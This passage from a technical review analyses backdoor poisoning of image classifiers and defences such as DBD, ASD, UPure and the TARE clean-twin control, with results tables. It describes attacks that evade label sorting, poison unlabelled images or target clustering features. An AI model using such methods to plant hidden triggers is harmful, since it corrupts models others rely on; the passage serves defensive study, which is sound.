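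Deleting the flagged images and retraining the network gives another indication of how many false labels matter. In the truck attack, 2,981 images were deleted, more than twice as many as needed to catch 90% of the changed labels. At most 150 false labels remained, and the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time. In the dog attack, 2,728 images were deleted, fewer than the 3,432 needed to catch 90%, so more than 150 false labels remained. The attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, against 6.1% for a network trained on correct labels.

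Which labels survive also seems to matter. The study counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with most of their neighbours' labels. It found none for trucks relabelled as deer, 265 for dogs relabelled as cats, and 72 and 82 for two other pairs of classes. In each of the three attacks that had such images, about 24% of triggered images were still classified as the attacker's class. Whether such images existed mattered more than how many there were, although the study tested only one pair with none.

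The study did not test relabelling, noise-robust losses, DBD or ASD. Semi-supervised training might suit this attack well, because the mislabelled images contain no trigger and become ordinary clean images once their false labels are removed. All the protection would then depend on the sorting, since cropping and colour changes cannot damage a trigger that is absent from the training data.

### Attackers who know the sorting rule

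Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each designed attacks on their own defences, and each of those attacks succeeded between 1% and 1.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' attack chooses a trigger $t$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}'} d\big(g(G(x;t)), \bar{g}'\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d(\bar{g}', \bar{g}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}'$ is the set of $M$ images to poison, $g$ is a network body that the attacker has trained, $d$ is a distance, $\bar{g}'$ is the centre of the poisoned images' features, and $\bar{g}_i$ is the centre of class $i$. The first term pulls the poisoned images together, and the second pushes them away from the ordinary classes. If the poisoned images also clustered together in the defender's features, the last layers could easily learn their false label, and the sort would then put those images in the trusted set.

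The attack does not simulate DBD's sorting or fine-tuning. Neither of Gao and colleagues' two attacks on ASD puts poisoned samples among the verified images or is designed to start the early feedback in ASD's first stage.

Gao and colleagues also tested DBD against their attack meant to slow the fall in poisoned samples' losses, at four limits on how much each pixel could change. DBD held the success rate to 0.8% or lower at the three smaller limits, but at the largest, 32 out of 255, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. ASD kept the success rate at 1.3% or lower at all four limits. DBD resisted the attack its own designers devised but failed, at the largest limit, against this one, which was designed for a different defence. No independent group appears to have run a comparable test of ASD.

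The attacker in the October 2026 study had more information, including the defender's scoring code, and chose which labels to change so that their scores stayed low. When the attacker targeted the class-average test, that test found only 1.4% of the changed labels in the dog attack, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. The class-average test had protected the model better when the attacker ignored the defence.

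Hiding the changes from the class-average test removed most of the backdoor's strength. After the defender deleted the 5% most suspicious images, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time. Deletion had lowered the rate by only four or five points, so even without a defence the attack would have succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the attacker who ignored the test. The neighbour test caught 45.0% of the changed labels, compared with 28.4% for the class-average test, but the attack still succeeded 22.2% of the time. Three training runs are too few to distinguish that rate from 24.2%.

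## Whether unlabelled poisoned images can bring the backdoor back

Deleting a poisoned image's label leaves the trigger in the image, and MixMatch then trains on that image with a label the network guesses. If the network guesses the target label for most triggered images, it can learn from its own guesses to link the trigger to that label. Attacks on semi-supervised learning have installed backdoors this way, some with success rates above 90%, by adding triggers to images that belong to the target class. A poison-label attack leaves triggered images from other classes in the suspect set, and these have mostly worked only when the network already had the backdoor.

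### From guessed label to backdoor

Under the CIFAR-10 patch attack, DBD's suspect set holds almost all of the 2,500 images with the square. If these images come evenly from the nine classes other than "cat" and the network guesses every class correctly, each of those nine labels goes to about 280 of them. The square no longer predicts any label, so a network that relied on it would make more mistakes than one that ignored it.

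The outcome changes if the network already associates the square with cats, because MixMatch sharpens each guess, which strengthens the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, if the network gives a triggered truck 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "cat", sharpening at the usual temperature of 0.5 turns this into 0.69 and 0.31. If the network fitted that label exactly, the next guess would sharpen to 0.84 for "truck" and the one after that to 0.96. If "cat" started at 0.6 instead, the same steps would end at "cat". Real training is less regular because the network fits many other images at the same time, but a small initial difference can decide which label the image keeps. This is consistent with the failure of DBD when Huang and colleagues trained its body on the poisoned labels.

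Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how poisoning unlabelled images differs from poisoning labelled data. The attacker controls only the images, while the network assigns the labels and may change them as it learns. FixMatch skips images when the network's guess is uncertain, so a poisoned image has no effect until the network is confident about it. The trigger also has to survive the cropping and distortion that semi-supervised methods apply.

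Researchers trained a network with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, using 250 labels, and put a trigger on 500 unlabelled images from the target class. They also altered these images to varying degrees, which changes how often the network guesses their true class. Their best attacks succeeded 96.9% of the time on average. In a separate check, an ordinary trained network mostly guessed the true class of lightly altered images, but its guesses for strongly altered ones were spread over many classes.

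### An earlier attack on single images

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) had already shown that unlabelled images can make a network mislabel its own data. This attack has no trigger. The attacker picks one test image and a wrong label for it, then adds unlabelled images that change gradually from a genuine example of the wrong class into the chosen image. The network labels the first of these images correctly, then gives the same label to each neighbouring image in turn until it mislabels the chosen one.

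With 40 labels on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, the attack worked in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch and five of eight against MixMatch. Adding labels reduced the successes against MixMatch to four with 250 labels and one with 4,000, but the attack still worked seven times against FixMatch with 4,000 labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the successes against MixMatch went from six to four to five as the number of labels increased. Eight attempts per setting are too few to measure the effect of labels precisely.

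Carlini also found that more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison. The attack rarely worked on older methods that reached about 60% accuracy, but it worked more than 80% of the time on the more recent MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. Carlini suggests this is because better methods learn more from the unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker puts there.

### Triggers on images of the target class

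The same relationship appears in backdoor attacks. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) tested five semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The labelled images were clean, and the attacker could change at most 0.2% of the training data (100 images on CIFAR-10).

Existing attacks did badly. DeHiB, for example, adds a fixed trigger to images from all classes, along with small distortions meant to make the network guess the target label. Random cropping disrupted the distortions, so the network gave the images various labels and the attack failed. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that poison-label attacks with fixed triggers failed completely for the same reason, though they give figures only for DeHiB.

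Their own attack uses only images from the target class and adds a faint pattern across each whole image. The network first learns the class from the clean labels and guesses the class of the triggered images correctly. Since they all share the pattern, the network then learns it as a simpler clue to the class. As training went on, FixMatch gave more of the triggered images the target label, and the attack success rate rose with that share.

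The table shows the results for MixMatch, in per cent.

| Dataset | Labels used | Accuracy, no attack | Success rate, DeHiB | Success rate, target-class attack | Accuracy, target-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 92.2 | 1.4 | 96.8 | 92.2 |
| SVHN | 250 | 94.4 | 3.2 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| STL-10 | 3,000 | 86.7 | 1.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 71.6 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 71.6 |

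The two attacks use different triggers as well as different image sources, so the table does not isolate the effect of the source. The explanation is still convincing, because an image's content decides the model's first guess at its label. If the target is "cat", a correct guess helps the defender when the triggered image shows a truck and the attacker when it shows a cat.

Labels alone offer little protection against this attack. MixMatch had 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, forty times as many as the other four methods, yet the attack succeeded against it more often than against any of the others. Shejwalkar and colleagues also added the pattern to 0.2% of a fully labelled CIFAR-10 and trained an ordinary classifier on it. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, or 88.9% with strong image alterations. The labels on the poisoned images were correct, so a defender who deletes them and relabels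 the images with an accurate network gets the same labels back.

The attack worked best when the attacker poisoned between 0.2% and 0.4% of the data. At higher rates, some triggered images received other labels, and the network learned to ignore the trigger. The attack was also less effective when the network recognised the target class poorly, as with birds and cats, on which FixMatch's accuracy was only 72% and 65%. Tests that use "cat" as the target, as Huang and colleagues do, may therefore understate the risk for easier classes.

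A small patch on target-class images worked much less well than the whole-image pattern. It succeeded 15.3% of the time against MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and between 1.1% and 10.1% against the other four methods. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to strong alterations that often cut out or cover the patch. MixMatch uses only flips and crops, which may be why the patch did best there. DBD also fine-tunes with MixMatch, so it has the least protection of this kind.

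### Self-training with poisoned and clean guesses

In these attacks the network starts with no backdoor. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that start with one. In self-training, a teacher model labels the data, a student learns from the teacher's most confident predictions, and the student then becomes the next teacher.

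The researchers treated 20% of CIFAR-10 as labelled, put a patch trigger and the target label on a tenth of those images, and trained the first teacher on the labelled set. The teacher reached 81.45% accuracy, and the attack succeeded every time. They then ran four rounds of self-training without the original labels and trained a final model from scratch on the guessed labels, so any backdoor in that model must have come through those labels.

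| Images that receive guessed labels | Poison in the unlabelled images | Benign accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | None | 80.06 | 0.81 |
| Unlabelled only | 10% | 72.22 | 100 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | None | 81.25 | 99.98 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 10% | 76.45 | 99.98 |

The first row shows that a backdoored teacher does no harm if it has no triggered images to label. In the third row, the only triggered images were the roughly 1,000 from the labelled part. The researchers had removed the false labels from these images, but the teacher assigned them again.

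Pal and colleagues tried two ways to improve the guesses. The first was to crop half of each originally labelled image and flip it upside down before the teacher labelled it, which makes the teacher less likely to recognise the trigger. With 10% of the unlabelled images poisoned, the attack still succeeded 75.0% of the time with a grey patch and 50.9% with a coloured one. With 1% poisoned, the rates fell to 2.4% and 5.0%, but accuracy was eight to ten points lower than the first teacher's. With this method, the clean-label attack still succeeded 44.9% of the time.

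The second way took the first round of guesses from SimCLR features. Pal and colleagues sorted the images into ten clusters, named each cluster after its most common label, and gave every image the name of its nearest cluster. The grey-patch attack, at a 10% poisoning rate, then succeeded 0.92% of the time. This result supports DBD's order of steps, since the triggered images were still in training and only the source of the guesses had changed. Pal and colleagues call it preliminary, and it covers one trigger. Accuracy was 71.95%, about ten points below the first teacher's, but this experiment used labels only to name the clusters, while DBD keeps 25,000 of them.

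Features learned without labels can still be poisoned, because an attacker can design the trigger for label-free training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies an attacker who adds triggered images to an unlabelled dataset. The victim learns features by comparing altered copies of images, much as SimCLR does, and groups the images into clusters. The attacker does not need access to the victim's model, because the attack relies on poisoned features carrying over between models. If SimCLR placed triggered images near the target class, even a classifier trained on correct labels would tend to predict the target label for them.

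### Defences built for semi-supervised learning

A defender cannot easily find poisoned unlabelled images by their loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that anti-backdoor learning failed against their attack because the losses on poisoned and clean unlabelled images were almost the same. Two later defences change how the network uses all the unlabelled images, without trying to find the poisoned ones.

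Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combine three steps. The first blurs the images, because the triggers that survive semi-supervised training tend to be fine repeating patterns. The second, complementary learning, trains the network on the classes to which an image does not belong. For an unlabelled image $x$, the chance of marking class $j$ as wrong is

$$\Pr(\text{not } j) = (1 - p_j(x))\,\sigma$$

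where $p_j(x)$ is the network's probability for class $j$, and $\sigma$ is the share of unlabelled images whose mildly and strongly altered copies get the same prediction. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine classes, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Each of those nine classes then has about a 49% chance of being marked as wrong, and "cat" has a 5% chance. The network learns that the image is not a truck or a ship, say, and to link the trigger with "cat" it would have to learn to rule out all nine. Early in training, when $\sigma$ is small, it receives few such labels.

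These two steps reduce accuracy a lot. Blurring removes detail, and complementary labels hold less information than ordinary ones, so the network needs longer to learn from them. The third step takes each unlabelled image that has been given a confident label and blends it into a labelled image, which always has the larger share. A bird image containing the trigger might then appear faintly in a picture labelled "horse". Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class, which weakens its link to the target class.

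The table shows benign accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, for FixMatch under the attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues. Training used 4,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and 2,500 for CIFAR-100.

| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Blurring | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
| Complementary learning | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Blending | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
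| Blurring and complementary learning | 84.1 / 0.4 | 51.3 / 0.3 |
| All three | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the first two steps lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and the third recovered 9.3 of them while the attack success rate rose by 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the first two lowered accuracy by 19.8 points and the third recovered 14.1, which left accuracy 5.7 points lower than without the defence. According to the abstract, the method "does not sacrifice accuracy on clean data", but according to the paper's later text it sometimes does. Blending may not account for all of the recovery, because the stage that introduces it also brings back ordinary training on guessed labels.

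MixMatch blends images in a similar way, so DBD's last stage includes a version of this third step. Yet the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time against MixMatch on CIFAR-10, while blending alone cut its success against FixMatch to 26.7%. One difference is that Wang, Geng and colleagues delay blending until the network has learned mainly from clean and complementary labels.

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) proposes UPure, which changes only the unlabelled images, before training starts. It separates each image into coarse and fine detail, adds random noise to the finest part, and reassembles the image. The defender needs no verified images beyond the labelled data already in use.

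On CIFAR-10, UPure cut the attack success rate to zero for FixMatch, UDA and FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch, and lowered their accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. For MixMatch, it cut the attack success rate from 98.14% to 0.20% but lowered accuracy from 92.71% to 87.57%. For ReMixMatch, the attack still succeeded 29.62% of the time. On STL-10, UPure raised MixMatch's accuracy by 2.6 points, perhaps because the noise acted as an extra image alteration.

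A defender who added UPure to DBD could lose more accuracy than the unlabelled images add. In the two-network defence of Zhu and colleagues, unlabelled images added between 1.2 and 1.8 points, while UPure lowered MixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.1 points. The loss might be smaller in DBD, where half of the images keep their labels and would not need the noise. UPure and blurring target fine patterns, so they would probably do less against a trigger made of broad shapes, such as the Hello Kitty picture in the blended attack.

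As a simpler remedy, both studies fine-tuned a backdoored FixMatch model on clean labelled images from CIFAR-10, without changing the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues found that the attack then succeeded 3.62% of the time, while Wang, Geng and colleagues found 86.5%. Both used the attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues at the same poisoning rate, so differences in the fine-tuning are a likely cause of the gap. A defender therefore cannot assume that a short final round of training on clean labels will remove a backdoor that came from the unlabelled images.

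### Fine-tuning after purification

The attacks on semi-supervised learning assume that the victim has few labels and trains a network from random weights. In DBD's last stage, the defender has 25,000 mostly correct labels and a network whose features come from SimCLR. The adaptive splitting of Gao and colleagues is closer to the setting these attacks assume, since it starts with only 100 trusted labels.

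Better features should protect against triggered images from other classes, because the model then guesses their labels correctly more often. DBD's success against the patch attack is consistent with this, since nearly all the poisoned images were in its suspect set.

A trained starting network has a different advantage on target-class images. If it already recognises cats, a triggered cat with the guessed label "cat" produces little loss and so changes the network only slightly. A network with random weights has a large loss on the same image, and learning the trigger is an easy way to reduce it. Wang, Geng and colleagues note that the success rate of these attacks tends to jump within the first 5,000 training steps, a phase that a pre-trained network partly skips. However, the classifier on DBD's frozen features is only about 82% accurate, so the network still has much to learn when MixMatch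 unfreezes the body.

Starting from pretrained weights can also help an attacker who knows them. Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled data and gave its weights to the attacker, who could then poison further training more easily. A defender can avoid this by running SimCLR from a private random initialization instead of downloading a public model.

DBD's clean-label tests come close to the dangerous case, because nearly all the cat images with the trigger stayed in training as unlabelled data. The attack still failed, but the attacker had distorted these images, so the network probably guessed many different classes for them. In the tests of Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attack of the same type succeeded only 1.1% of the time against MixMatch. The attack that did succeed in their tests leaves the images' content intact.

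Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of fine-tuning after purification. Their repair method weakens the backdoor before training on unlabelled data. Including poisoned images in that data made a noticeable difference only for ATTEQ-NN, the attack the repair had removed least well. Unlabelled poison may therefore slightly strengthen a backdoor that has been only partly removed.

No published test appears to combine a purified network, many trusted labels and undistorted target-class images with a trigger that survives cropping. Such a test would run DBD's last stage twice from the same network, with and without the triggered images in the suspect set, and compare the attack success rates. It would also keep the triggered images out of the trusted set, because a backdoor could otherwise come from their retained labels.

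## Measuring the accuracy recovered

Papers on backdoor defences usually report the accuracy lost to a defence by subtracting the defended model's accuracy from that of the poisoned, undefended model. The difference depends on both the defence and how well the undefended model was trained. Xu and colleagues show in *TARE* that most of the defences they tested also lower the accuracy of models without a backdoor, and that a single learning-rate setting can turn an apparent gain into a loss. They tested no semi-supervised defence, so how much DBD and ASD lower a clean model's accuracy is mostly unknown. Dependence on the undefended model's training also affects one of ASD's most striking results, an accuracy 2.7 points higher than the undefended model's on a subset of ImageNet.

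### Restored compared with what

Suppose a network trained on poisoned data reaches 94% accuracy and a defence lowers that to 93%, a reported loss of one point. If the same network would have reached 95% with clean training data, the attack and the defence together lowered its accuracy by two points. But if the defence lowers accuracy by one point on every network, poisoned or not, removing the backdoor caused no additional loss.

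Huang et al. and Gao et al. both compare their defences with a poisoned network. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) instead compares its filtering method with a network trained on the full, unpoisoned dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 91% after the defence and about 93% for the unpoisoned network. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, both reached about 94%. Yang et al. also include a clean reference in their tests of SCR.

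A clean reference shows how far the defended model is from what the defender would have had without the attack. Working out how much of that gap comes from the poison and how much from the defence also requires running the defence on a clean model.

### The never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues therefore train a second model with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison, and apply the same defence to it. They call this *never-poisoned twin*'s loss of accuracy the *tare*, after the container weight subtracted when weighing something.

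Let $Q_p$ and $Q_t$ be the accuracies of the poisoned model and its twin before the defence, and $Q_p'$ and $Q_t'$ their accuracies after it. The reported cost then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q_p - Q_p'}_{\text{reported cost}} = \underbrace{Q_t - Q_t'}_{\text{tare}} + \underbrace{\big[(Q_p - Q_p') - (Q_t - Q_t')\big]}_{\text{extra loss when poisoned}}$$

Their main experiment uses BackdoorBench's code to train a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a patch attack on 10% of the images. They repeated the whole procedure, from poisoning to defence, with eleven random seeds. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin's training data includes ten poisoned images, too few for the patch attack to work. When they also trained twins with no poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

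The results for fine-tuning on verified images show how the split works. The accuracies below, in per cent, follow from the reported averages.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.65 | 90.64 | 1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 |

A conventional paper would report an accuracy loss of 1.01 points. Of that loss, 0.13 points (the tare) occur even when the model is not poisoned, and the other 0.88 occur only when it is. The repaired model is 3.07 points less accurate than the undefended twin, and poisoning had caused 2.06 points of that gap before fine-tuning began.

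The next table lists the reported drop in accuracy and the tare, in percentage points, for all eight defences. A negative drop means accuracy rose. This report has not yet described two of the defences. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, and shared adversarial unlearning trains the model to resist small image changes that fool both the poisoned model and the model being repaired.

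| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-pruning lowers a clean model's accuracy by one percentage point, so it is not as harmless as it seems. Anti-backdoor learning severely reduces the accuracy of the backdoored model's clean counterpart, probably because when a dataset contains almost no poison, nearly all the images the method unlearns are clean.

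Shared adversarial unlearning and I-BAU lower the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's, so the extra loss when poisoned is negative. The poisoned model started about two points below the twin, so it had less accuracy to lose. The negative value does not mean that removing a backdoor improves a model.

Xu and colleagues therefore don't treat the extra loss as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. They tested this interpretation on clean models that they had deliberately made less accurate, for which the true loss from backdoor removal is zero. When they gave 3% of the training images wrong labels, the models started 1.21 points below their twins and the calculated extra loss was −0.65 points. When they instead trained on only 75% of the data, the models started 1.12 points lower and the extra loss was +0.25 points, which is within chance. Similar starting gaps can thus produce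 different results depending on their cause. Xu and colleagues publish the tare next to the reported accuracy loss and do not try to correct the reported figure.

### A learning-rate setting that reversed the result

Most recipes reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which usually improves the final accuracy. BackdoorBench reduces it gradually over 100 epochs for most attacks. For the WaNet, input-aware and BPP attacks, its settings first reduce the rate at epoch 100, when training stops, so the reduction has no effect. The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old reduction points.

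Xu and colleagues changed only this setting and repeated the WaNet experiment with eleven seeds. They did the reverse with the patch attack, replacing its working schedule with the one that never reduces the rate. The baseline subtracted in the table is the average for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Undefended twin's accuracy (%) | Tare (points) |
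|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never reduced (original setting) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Gradually reduced | 94.18 | +0.78 |
| Patch | Gradually reduced (original setting) | 93.71 | +0.50 |
| Patch | Never reduced | 91.09 | −2.08 |

With the original WaNet setting, the three defences appear to raise a clean model's accuracy by 1.84 points, but with the working schedule they lower it by 0.78 points. Under both attacks, whether the clean model's accuracy rises or falls depends on the learning-rate schedule, so the attack cannot be the cause.

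Fine-tuning probably raises some models' accuracy by completing training that the original recipe left unfinished. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the poisoned models' accuracies differed by up to 31 points before the defence, but by at most 3.5 points after fine-tuning or distillation. Models that start below this narrower range seem to gain accuracy from the defence, while those that start above it seem to lose some.

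Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence, and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depend on these under-trained models. One of them, on a repair method called TSBD, reports an average accuracy of 91.70% on CIFAR-10, against 91.34% without a defence. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on a never-poisoned WaNet twin, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule and fell by 2.59 with the working one.

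The experiments use only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at a poisoning rate of 1% most of the models did not learn the backdoor, so those runs were void. But Xu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions in advance and report the ones that failed. The reversal also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100, with a different network, and in a second software package.

The same effect may explain the 4.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 that Zhang and colleagues report for their repair method. Applying the same repair to an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would show how much of that gain came from the extra training.

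### BackdoorBench's rating

*BackdoorBench*, an obvious source of independent results on semi-supervised defences, includes DBD but not ASD among its 32 defences. Xu and colleagues include neither DBD nor ASD among the eight defences in their main table or the other eight they used elsewhere in the study.

The benchmark combines security and accuracy in a single *defence effectiveness rating*:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0, \Delta A) - \max(0, \Delta Q) + 1\big]$$

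Here $\Delta A$ is the drop in attack success rate and $\Delta Q$ is the drop in benign accuracy, both as fractions. A defence that completely removes a backdoor that always succeeds, without lowering benign accuracy, scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5.

The formula counts a gain in accuracy as zero. In Gao and colleagues' tests on the ImageNet subset, ASD raised accuracy under the patch attack from 79.5% to 83.3% and cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.1%. Its rating would be 0.9985, the same as for a defence that removed the backdoor equally well but left accuracy at 79.5%. The rule keeps an under-trained reference from inflating a defence's score, but it also hides the accuracy gain, which is a sign that something is wrong with the reference.

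A DBD score from this benchmark would need careful interpretation on WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack. DBD trains its own network from scratch on a separate schedule, so poor training of the undefended model lowers the reference accuracy without affecting DBD. For WaNet, the faulty setting lowered the clean twin's accuracy by 2.7 points, which could make DBD's accuracy loss look too small by about that much.

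### The clean control for DBD and ASD

Defences that train from scratch need a slightly different control, because there is no finished model to repair. The tare for ASD would be the difference in accuracy between two networks trained on the same clean dataset, one with ordinary training and one with ASD. Gao and colleagues report 93.8% for ASD on clean CIFAR-10, but give no accuracy for ordinary training. The table shows which of the four accuracies they report, in per cent. The figures for poisoned data are averages over six attacks.

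| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe, poisoned data | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| ASD, poisoned data | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary recipe, clean data | Not reported | Not reported |
| ASD, clean data | 93.8 | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10, ASD was only half a point more accurate on clean data than on poisoned data, so most of its accuracy loss probably comes from the method itself. Yang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.0% on clean CIFAR-10. If Gao and colleagues' network would have done the same, ASD itself lowers accuracy on clean data by about 1.2 points, which is more than its reported loss of 0.9. This estimate is rough and could be wrong by several tenths of a point, because the two groups may have used different training recipes. The missing run, ordinary training of Gao and colleagues' network on clean data, would take about half an hour, judging by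 Zhao and Wressnegger's timings.

Huang and colleagues' main results don't include a run of DBD on clean data. DBD, too, probably loses some accuracy when trained on clean data, because it removes the labels from half of the training set whether or not the data is poisoned.

### ASD's gain on the ImageNet subset

Gao and colleagues attribute ASD's higher accuracy on the ImageNet subset to its ability to purify poisoned samples and make better use of them. This can explain only a small part of the gain. At most 5% of the training images were poisoned, and Yang and colleagues lost only a tenth of a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they removed the poisoned images.

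The difference in training is a more likely cause. ASD trained for 30 more epochs than the undefended network and used MixMatch, which blends images, instead of ordinary cross-entropy. Judging by the main training stage of anti-backdoor learning, an ordinary epoch took about 42 seconds, so the undefended network's 90 epochs would take about 3,800 seconds, roughly a seventh of ASD's computing time.

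Gao and colleagues also tested CutMix, a stronger image alteration that pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy from 94.2% to 95.4%, but five of the six attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Higher accuracy than an undefended network's is therefore not evidence that a defence has removed a backdoor.

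The undefended network may also be an unusually weak reference on this dataset. Anti-backdoor learning, which trains for 95 epochs and uses no unlabelled images, was more accurate than it under four of the six attacks, by 0.1 to 3.6 points. The best-of-six tuning inflates that method's results, but a gain of 3.6 points is hard to explain by selection alone. The undefended network's accuracy ranged from 78.2% under the input-aware attack to 82.5% under the blended attack. ASD gained nothing under the blended attack, where the undefended network was most accurate, and 5.0 points under WaNet, where the undefended network reached 79.1%.

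Poisoning might have lowered the undefended network's accuracy, in which case some of ASD's gain would be real recovery. The subset has about 1,300 training images per class, so a 5% poisoning rate adds about 1,900 mislabelled images to the target class. Most images with that label then carry the trigger, and the network may learn little about the class itself. But the target class has only about 50 of the 1,500 test images, so the undefended network would have to misclassify about 40 more of those 50 than ASD does to explain the whole 2.7-point gap. If the damage to the target class was smaller, the other classes would have to account for the rest.

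Chance could also explain part of the gap. A 2.7-point difference is about 40 test images, and all six attacks use the same 1,500 images, so averaging over the attacks does not remove the effect of an unusual test set.

Three further training runs on clean data would separate these explanations, ideally with several seeds each:

- The ordinary 90-epoch recipe. If it reaches about 82.7%, the poison had lowered the undefended network's accuracy and ASD restored it.
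- ASD. If it beats the ordinary recipe by about as much as it does on poisoned data, the gain has nothing to do with the backdoor.
- An ordinary network with all its labels, trained for as long as ASD and with the same optimiser, image alterations and blending. If it matches or beats ASD, the gain comes from the longer and stronger training and not from the semi-supervised handling of suspect images.

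The last run would also supply the kind of control that is missing from Huang and colleagues' ablation of DBD.

### Target-class accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on cats lowers the average by only one point. ASD's average loss of 0.9 points could come from a small decline in every class or a nine-point decline in a single class.

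The target class is the most likely to lose accuracy, because it contains the mislabelled images and a defence that flags them will also flag some genuine members of the class. SCR lost 2.3 points on the target class while its average accuracy barely changed. DBD and ASD keep the flagged images without their labels, which may reduce this loss, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report accuracy by class in their main results.

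*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports per-class accuracy for a defence that adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch may also absorb some easy clean images at first, so extra losses transfer what it has learned about them back to the main network. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the defended models' accuracy in each class was close to that of models trained on clean data, with small drops in some classes.

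Judging accuracy on the target class also requires a clean model for comparison, because low accuracy on cats, the usual target, may reflect how hard that class is. High accuracy can mislead too, because a model that labels too many images "cat" will recognise most real cats. Measuring the share of trigger-free images from other classes that it labels "cat" would reveal this.

### Variation between runs

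Many differences between defences are about as large as the variation between runs. When Gao and colleagues repeated ASD with five random sets of verified images, the standard deviation of its accuracy was between 0.5 and 0.7 points, depending on the attack. Under the patch attack, ASD loses 1.5 points of accuracy in the main result and 2.4 points in the average of these runs.

A single run can also test a defence on a model with a weak backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' WaNet experiment with BackdoorBench's original schedule, the attack success rate before any defence was only 37% to 75% in three of the eleven seeds, and at least 94% in the other eight.

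The measured loss of accuracy when a defence is applied to a clean model varies more for some defences than for others. For fine-tuning, distillation, fine-pruning and shared adversarial unlearning, using a clean model trained with a different seed changed the result by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For the other four defences, the change was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so a single clean run gives little information about how much accuracy they remove.

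### Objections to the clean control

A defender who receives a poorly trained model gains from fine-tuning it, whatever the reason for the improvement. For example, fine-tuning might raise the accuracy of a supplier's WaNet model from 90% to 93%. Xu and colleagues accept this, but point out that the gain does not come from removing the backdoor and cannot be compared across attacks. The argument is also weaker for DBD and ASD, since their users train the network themselves and could choose a better ordinary training recipe.

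A poor reference does not change how defences rank against a given attack, because each defence is compared with the same undefended model. When Xu and colleagues used a clean twin as the reference in BackdoorBench's rating, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed places under any attack. The problem therefore does not affect ASD's two-point advantage over DBD on CIFAR-10, since Gao and colleagues measured both against the same undefended networks.

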